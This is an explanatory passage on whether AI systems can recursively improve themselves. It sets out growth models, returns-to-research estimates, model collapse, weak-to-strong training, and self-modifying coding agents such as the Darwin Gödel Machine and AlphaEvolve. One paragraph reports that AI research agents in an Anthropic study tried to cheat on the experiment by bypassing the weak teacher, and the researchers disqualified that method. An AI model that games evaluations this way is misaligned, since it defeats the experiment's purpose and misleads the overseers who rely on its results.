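One curve can have both kinds of crossing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

*f(c)* = 110*c*² / (1,000 + *c*²)

This curve rises above the diagonal at 10 and falls back below it at 100. The table follows two lineages of machines, one starting below the threshold of 10 and the other above it.

| Generation | Line starting at 9 | Line starting at 11 |
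|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 42.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 70.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

In the second line, each gain is about twice the one before up to the fifth generation, so the plateau at 100 can't be predicted from those generations. Thorstad gives a real example of the same problem. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched past data well, but growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

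Good's reasoning holds up better on the graph than its critics sometimes allow, but it proves less than he thought. If a better designer always has a better best design, the curve always slopes upwards. If people's best design is also a machine better than themselves, then that machine can design something better than itself, because it was the best that people could design. The same step applies to every later machine, so each is better than the last. But the gains can shrink. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

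The square-law calculation from the previous section gives another curve of this kind. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam has the AI's intelligence level off at twice its original value, well above that of the people who built it.

The curve needs amending for software, because a program can keep its current design if its best new one is worse. Improvement then stops without any decline.

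Walsh objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. This is a fair warning about words like "explosion", but it doesn't affect whether a machine outranks its parent, because the result is the same on any scale that preserves their order.

### Ceilings and slowdowns

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves answered the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. They used the term "complexity brake" for the tendency of research on natural systems to need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as it goes deeper. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding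 of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

This argument concerns when a singularity might occur. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves supposed that one "might one day occur", but a very long time from now. The brake applies mainly to the first route. AI developers have since made much progress by training large networks on data, without a detailed theory of the brain, much as Lem had expected.

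Walsh's example, in which each gain is half the one before, puts a ceiling on total improvement, but he offers it only as a possibility. His more distinctive objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability at it. By 2016, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people. People, though intelligent, also struggle to raise their own intelligence, and measured IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

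The objection is right about speech recognition, but Chalmers's version of the argument already allows for it. His version requires an ability that feeds back into design, as programming and planning experiments might, and recognising speech doesn't do this. Walsh also sees no reason for the tipping point, if there is one, to lie at the human level. On the graph, both people and an AI somewhat better than people could be to the left of the crossing.

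François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, came closest to defending the degeneracy claim for minds. In a 2017 essay he asked whether superhuman AIs would be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." No person has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and he saw no reason why a single AI should do better. He expected civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and institutions, to build superhuman AI and to keep progressing steadily, without an intelligence explosion.

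*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes the inference from civilisation to a single machine. That inference seems to assume that no single agent can get much further on a problem than all of humanity has, which was already false for chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing relative of AlphaZero, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. Having more minds doesn't guarantee better results either. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, advised by four strong players.

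Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so these examples don't show that a machine could do the same for AI design. But the historical evidence for Chollet's claim is also limited. Organised attempts to build a mind go back only to the 1950s, and all the designers have been human, unable to copy themselves to share the work. An AI that can copy itself resembles a research institute more than a person, and Chollet agreed that institutions can build things their members can't.

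Chollet and MIRI also disagreed about how self-improving systems behave in practice. Chollet argued that science, industry and investment all contain feedback loops but still make roughly linear progress, because bottlenecks appear elsewhere. MIRI replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, but largely agreed that science had progressed linearly in recent decades. It blamed human bureaucracy and doubted that a single AI would suffer from it. Neither side had measured how AI research would progress if machines did it.

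In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's argument to the medieval proof that defines God as the greatest imaginable being and concludes that God must exist. He thinks the conclusion in both depends mostly on the definition. Chiang imagines that a person with an IQ of 300 could raise other people's IQ to 200 and no further. He calls this a plateau, but on the graph it is a point below the diagonal, where the designer produces something less intelligent than itself. He also notes that people with an IQ of 130 can't raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be an easier problem.

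Chiang's best example is a compiler, which translates the code that a programmer writes into instructions a machine can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler and writes the code for a better one. The old compiler translates this code into a program that produces fast software but is itself slow, because the old compiler made it. The new compiler then translates its own code, and the result produces fast software and also runs fast. Compiling the code a third time changes nothing. Yampolskiy describes a similar process for a program that optimises other programs. It might gain 20% the first time it optimises itself, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds.

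Both programs stop improving for the same reason. The compiler's design is in the code the programmer wrote, and recompiling never changes that code. Recompiling is closer to von Neumann's exact self-reproduction than to self-improvement. A system that rewrites its design might also level off, but the compiler is not evidence that it would.

Chiang then asked what one AI could achieve in a hundred years. At a thousand lines a day, a program as able as an average programmer would write 36.5 million lines in a century, fewer than the 45 million in Windows XP. Writing a smarter AI also needs new ideas, which he thought came from many people building on one another's work. He allowed that a digital civilisation might do it, but guessed that it might take several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one equal to a physicist with a doctorate. This guess assumes that AIs would resemble a human population,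 but software can be copied, so a developer who has trained one such physicist can make more without first training thousands of weaker programs. Chiang argued only that Good had given no sound reason to expect an intelligence explosion, and didn't claim that one is impossible.

Thorstad takes the same position, with more evidence about growth. He argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, because its productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a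 pond where only the wary fish remain. Having a machine do the research doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits slow most growth, and that large increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power coincided with roughly linear gains in performance.

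The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they look. They use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, so Walsh's point about scales counts against the sceptics here.

Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. This is one case from the very beginning of a field, when easy discoveries are most plentiful. It also isn't clear that the difference in ability was small, or that Turing's machines had any ability to design. Thorstad's arguments don't establish a ceiling, and he says they don't show that an explosion is physically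 impossible. They are reasons to expect progress to slow unless something offsets the growing difficulty.

### How long each doubling takes

An improvement in AI software makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets the same computers do more research, in effect adding researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

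Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computers is fixed. Let *A* be the software's efficiency, meaning how much research it does per unit of computation, and let *S* be all the research effort so far. From the definition of *r*:

1. Efficiency grows as *Sʳ*, so doubling it requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much cumulative effort.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the doubling before it.
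3. The AI now works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, which halves the time needed.

Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. Above 1, each is shorter than the last. Below 1, each is longer.

With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first, or 1/(1 − 0.89). If the first takes six months, the model reaches infinite efficiency in under five years. Physical limits would stop a real system before that, though it might improve a great deal first. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so efficiency grows more and more slowly but without limit. Ten doublings take about 53 times as long as the first, or nearly 27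 years if the first takes six months.

Older forecasts look extreme by this measure. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky imagined computing speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months. The intervals halve like this only if every doubling takes the same amount of effort, with no diminishing returns. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures correspond to an *r* of about 4.5.

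Even with *r* below 1, progress could surge when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that companies could soon run several orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose research effort jumps a hundredfold and *r* is 0.7. A doubling of efficiency that would have taken a year now takes less than four days. Each later doubling takes longer, but the first ten still fit into about six and a half months, and the seventeenth is the first to take more than a year. Efficiency could therefore rise a thousandfold before anyone had time to respond, even though progress was slowing throughout.

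The model behind these figures is a special case of one that economists use for research in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a group that studies trends in AI, writes it as

(1/*A*) × *dA*/*dt* = θ*A*^(−β)*E*^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. *E* is the research effort at a given moment, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, λ measures how much more progress comes from more researchers working at once, and θ is a constant. The returns parameter *r* is λ/β. The simple formula assumes that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but researchers may get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and all of them together take about 18 times as long as the first. A lower λ leaves the threshold at an *r*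 of 1 but makes both the acceleration above it and the hundredfold burst gentler.

### Estimates of the returns

When efficiency and cumulative effort both grow exponentially, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run an image-recognition program at a given standard fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They estimate that efficiency doubled about every 15 months. At that pace, *r* is above 1 only if research effort took longer than 15 months to double. Drawing on several fields and using the number of researchers as a measure of effort, they conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1.

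Epoch AI's most reliable figure comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change, which gives a detailed record of effort, and they estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Epoch AI converted these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and found an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, ten doublings take about 21 times as long as the first. But the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the data don't show which side of it Stockfish is on.

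The median estimates were above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that solve logic problems. None of these estimates differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount, and each relied on a single average growth rate for efficiency. The model requires a measure of how much work a finished system does per unit of computation, but the vision data measured how efficiently a system trains, and the reinforcement-learning data measured how few examples it needs. Epoch AI gave more weight to Stockfish for these reasons.

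In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found an *r* of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Research seems to yield much higher returns in software than in the average industry. Thorstad's evidence from drugs and farming is therefore a poor guide to *r* for AI, although the model already includes his general point that new ideas get harder to find.

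Later estimates have not settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that lie on both sides of 1, so they are compatible with progress that accelerates for years and with progress that starts slowing down at once. It also points out that the measures of research effort and results are poor. Counting authors, for instance, gives similar weight to a graduate student's first paper and a year of work by a large laboratory.

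### Whether computing power holds research back

All these estimates may overstate what more researchers could do on their own, because they credit researchers with all the progress. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the computers available to them improved enormously over the same years, so faster computers may have made some of the discoveries possible. Epoch AI considers this a serious reason for caution, because hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates.

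Suppose that research needs both thinking and experiments, and that doubling the thinking while computing power stays fixed multiplies useful effort by only 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%. The threshold for *r* would then rise from 1 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so an *r* of 1.2 would no longer be enough for acceleration.

In the worst case for an intelligence explosion, thinking can't replace experiments at all. Once there are enough AI researchers to plan every experiment the computers can run, adding more achieves nothing. Useful effort then stays constant, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, so progress slows but never reaches a ceiling. With an *r* of 1.2, the first ten doublings together would take about 411 times as long as the first alone. Without the bottleneck, the same *r* would fit all the doublings, however many, into about nine times the length of the first.

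Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computation that experiments need. If a new training method needs half the computation, the same computers can run twice as many trials of a given kind. That restores the feedback loop as long as experiments that are small or need little computation remain informative, but not if researchers have to test each idea on the largest models, which keep growing. Eth and Davidson also consider training time. If every new generation takes three months to train, the time between generations can't shrink towards zero, however good the researchers are. They suggest that efficiency gains could progressively shorten training, although developers have often used such gains to train larger systems for just as long.

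Others have guessed at the size of the bottleneck. MIRI supposed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but whose computers had not sped up to match, might make progress 50 times as fast. Thorstad uses a stricter rule from computing, in which the parts of a process that are hard to improve limit the speed of the whole. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. That would still be a dramatic change in AI research, but it would happen only once. To keep accelerating, the AI would have to keep speeding up the remaining tenth.

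Assuming fixed hardware also favours the sceptics, because companies keep buying chips and AI can help to design better ones. Epoch AI notes that the conditions for explosive growth are much easier to meet when software and hardware improve together, although building chip factories and power stations takes longer than improving software.

The returns model also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still steer part of the work, their time can limit the pace, as in Thorstad's rule about the parts that resist improvement. So steady progress at a laboratory that has automated only some of its research would not show that *r* is below 1.

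## 2016 to 2026: what learning systems have produced

The returns model assumes that an AI can make software better than its own. Researchers can often test this directly by scoring a trained system and its teacher on the same task. If the degeneracy claim held for learning, no student would outscore its teacher.

### Models that learn from their own output

The best evidence for the degeneracy claim is model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on text or images that the previous generation produced, and the output gets worse and less varied. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the main cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die will never land on 2, no matter how many times they repeat the process. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time.

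Rare words and facts can disappear from language models in the same way. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) works out the simplest case, in which each generation learns its data perfectly but is trained on only a limited sample. The process ends with a single item repeated forever, and an item that made up 1% of the original data has a 1% chance of being that item. Real models can also go wrong because they are too simple for their data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or because the training method fails to find the best fit.

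To test this on a real model, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts real text badly. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

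Training on the real text had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which seems to mean that perplexity rose by that much from 34. These models still predicted the text better than the original model had before training on it, but their writing drifted off topic. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

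Shumailov and colleagues probably made the loss of rare cases worse by generating text with a method that searches for likely sequences. But the die example shows that some loss would occur even without that method.

### What happens when developers keep the original data

Developers usually keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which suggests that the original data don't have to come from people, as long as they are kept.

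A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight line to noisy data and so introduces some error. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount, and the total error grows without limit. If developers keep all the data, the *i*th generation's data make up only 1/*i* of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum of these contributions never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first. If developers discard the old data but generate a larger artificial dataset each time, each contribution shrinks only as 1/*i*, so the total error grows slowly but without limit.

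| Generations | New data replace old | New data replace old, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In models that generate pictures of faces, keeping the data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the later pictures.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes more pessimistically that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and artificial data unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the subject, even 0.1% of artificial data can stop a model from improving further. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing over the generations, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares it with a model trained on the same amount of purely real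 data. A line of models can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The first test matters more for the degeneracy claim, because the claim is that each generation must be worse than the last.

Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided the samples are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though no data are discarded. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses a mathematical model of simple networks to predict that repeated learning can even add order, with generations trained on one another's output settling into a stable, structured language.

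### Why pure imitation has no direction

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use model collapse to argue that self-training alone cannot start an intelligence explosion. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to possible texts, and let R be those of a successor that trains on its output. The successor's average training loss is

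H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the old model, so the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor, R, is from the old model, Q, and it is zero only when they are the same. With unlimited data, the best successor is therefore an exact copy. Any difference from the old model counts as an error, even if it is useful.

With limited data, the successor tends to lose variety as well. Let V be the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation draws *N* samples and copies their frequencies, then on average

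V(next) = (1 − 1/*N*) V(now)

For a fair die, V starts at 0.83. With ten rolls per generation, it falls on average to 0.29 after ten generations and to 0.004 after fifty. With a thousand rolls per generation, it is still about 0.82 after ten generations.

The argument rests on strong assumptions: the successor aims only to match its parent, each sample completely replaces the earlier data, and nothing outside the loop judges the result. The formula for V describes simple resampling, not neural network training in general. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this, and they withdraw as too strong the idea that a loop needs some fixed minimum share of outside data. Suppose sampling errors are small enough to ignore. If outside data make up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9,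 1/16 and so on, about half of the error never disappears.

They also exempt systems whose results can be checked independently. The rules of chess determine who won a game of self-play, a proof checker can reject a bad proof, and a clock can show whether a rewritten program runs faster. The title says that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this term by what a system does, so a neural network counts if it builds and tests explicit programs, equations or other models. They name two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, as better candidates than purely statistical language models, though still limited ones.

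Model collapse resembles what happens to robot arms that assemble copies of themselves without sensing their errors. In both cases, successive generations degenerate, and a good enough check can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues ask the harder question of what happens when the check itself has to improve. A score in chess stays meaningful however strong the players become, but an AI expanding into new fields would need new tests. If it wrote them all itself, it might only become more consistent with its own mistakes.

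### Imitators that play better than their models

A model that imitates people can outperform them if those people make different mistakes from one another. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, and both played at about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score more than 90% of the points against an opponent rated 1000.

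The gain comes from a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves about as often as the players in its data did. Near zero, it always picks the move it considers most likely. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move only as often as the players do, but one that always picks the most common move finds the best move every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players.

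Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model that copies the proportions can never beat the best of its sources, so some such vote is necessary to beat it. In real games, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Its data contained less variety, and the researchers suspect that the mistakes stronger players still make are too similar for a vote to remove. They also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find a solution no human expert could.

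Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same effect on factual knowledge. They invented many facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because about 20 experts give the right answer to each question while the wrong answers are scattered.

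A vote fails when most people share the same misconception. The model can still do well if experts write more about the subjects they know, because its training data then contains more good answers than bad ones on each subject. It can also combine facts. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a model that learns to connect the two can give her country of birth, though neither expert could. A vote could not produce this answer, because it appears nowhere in the sources. The result is still consistent with the limits of information theory, because the sources contain everything needed to work it out.

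### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model to train a strong one, to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task using correct answers, and had it label new examples. They then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes.

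They scored the result by the share of the performance gap it recovered. If the teacher gets 60% right and GPT-4 would get 90% after training on correct answers, a student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when an extra term in the training encouraged it to make confident predictions. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

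This is weaker evidence against the degeneracy claim than it looks, because the small model did not build GPT-4. People had trained GPT-4 on a vast amount of text, and Burns and colleagues suggest that the small model's labels mostly drew out what GPT-4 had already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops that explanation mathematically and assumes that the student model has relevant knowledge.

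Other theories also assume that the student has some advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: a larger capacity, stronger or different safeguards against fitting noise, or a training run that stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. The gain can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that, for one type of simple network and target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth.

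*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) includes a fairer test, in which the teacher and student are the same size. A model with a billion weights answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. After training on a random selection of its own answers to other questions, it reached 49.0%. Training only on answers that a filter selected as trustworthy brought it to 50.5%, slightly more than the 49.6% from training on correct answers. So a student can outperform a teacher of the same size, but most of the gain came without the filter and may reflect practice with this kind of question rather than new knowledge.

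The filter is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. The researchers also used it to train a chain of models on chess puzzles, in which each student became the teacher of the next, larger one. The chain started with a model with 0.6 billion weights that solved 6.9% of the puzzles. The table gives the percentage its successors solved.

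| Student's size | Taught directly by the 0.6-billion model | Taught through the chain | Taught with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 35.4 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 8 billion | 38.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| 14 billion | 44.1 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

Training on a weak model's answers worked better than training on the correct ones, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The answer key was also sometimes flawed. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the official solution, and many of these were just as good or better. But the chain doesn't show improvement without people, because people had trained every larger student in advance and supplied the correct answers used to train the filter.

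In 2026 AI systems also worked on methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent a week on this weak-to-strong training and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then designed and ran their own experiments for five days, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 97%, for about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks the copies had not worked on. It gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model with the company's production system.

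The copies also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The same kind of vote helped the chess models, but here it defeated the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers disqualified it.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for a practical AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats three steps:

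1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on faults in real software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

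In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and the scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another, there was no archive, so each agent could build only on the latest version. Progress was also worse there, because one bad change held back everything after it. Two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a rule of always keeping the best agent would have missed the winner.

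Von Neumann's machine could give its offspring an extra device D only if somebody had already described D on the tape. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked out the extra parts themselves, using test results as a guide, much as Ashby had proposed. But every agent used the same language model, and people had written the tests and the rules for choosing parents. The researchers left open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

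Coding was a convenient choice, because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting its own code. Walsh's objection, that being good at a task differs from being good at improving, applies in most other fields. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry, where an agent that writes better poems does not necessarily program better. The earlier system used a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. The *Hyperagents* system lets agents rewrite this procedure as well.

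The hyperagents matched the earlier system's gains in coding and did much better at reviewing papers and designing goals for robots. They gave themselves a permanent memory and a way to track which changes had worked. Agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks were then better at producing new agents to grade mathematics solutions. Nearly all of that benefit came from the part that modifies agents, so the ability to improve had itself improved. However, the language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or accelerating progress.

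The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, which resembles the NASA team's fertility test. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. Systems that depend on their own judgement do worse. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a model that repeatedly revises its own text usually stops improving after a few rounds, and it often fails to correct an error even when told where the error is.

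### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, improves other programs instead of itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. Other developers have since built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

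AlphaEvolve has improved some of the programs used to build AI. It sped up a key part of the code for Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, by up to 32.5%. According to Google Cloud, its improved task scheduling recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this is a feedback loop of the kind Good described, but a very weak one. At 1% per generation, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

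AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best general method until then, which Volker Strassen discovered in 1969.

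Researchers also used AlphaEvolve on a harder problem, the exponent that determines how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it rewrote a program that searches for upper limits on this exponent. Each trial took about five hours, and the researchers confirmed the final result with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. Other AI work soon overtook this result. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That is a true plateau, but it comes from the problem itself and applies equally to people and machines.

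### Whether an AI has built its equal

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. At the thousand lines a day that Chiang allowed a programmer, writing that much code would take about a year and a half. But Claude had a complete, working original to follow and to compare its translation with. The project therefore shows how much an AI can build from an existing design, and gives little evidence about whether it could design something as capable as itself.

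In that stronger sense, there is no published case of an AI building its equal without people. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite a language model's training code and produce a new model, but the researchers left this for later because training is expensive. Anthropic states that the leading models now help develop their successors. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

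Even Bun's 535,000 lines are few compared with the many billions of weights in a large language model. But an AI can write a short training program that, with enough data and computers, can produce a network of almost any size. The number of parts therefore does not by itself prevent an AI from building something as complex as itself.

Description length is no obstacle either, because a system that learns from new data or test results takes in information from outside. Description length is also a poor measure of progress. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solved two and a half times as many tasks as the original, although the two differed only in the code around the language model, a tiny fraction of the whole system.

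Several of these systems produced something more capable than themselves on particular tests, which refutes the degeneracy claim for those tasks. But without reusing a model that people had already trained, none of them produced a system that matched its builder at everything the builder could do.

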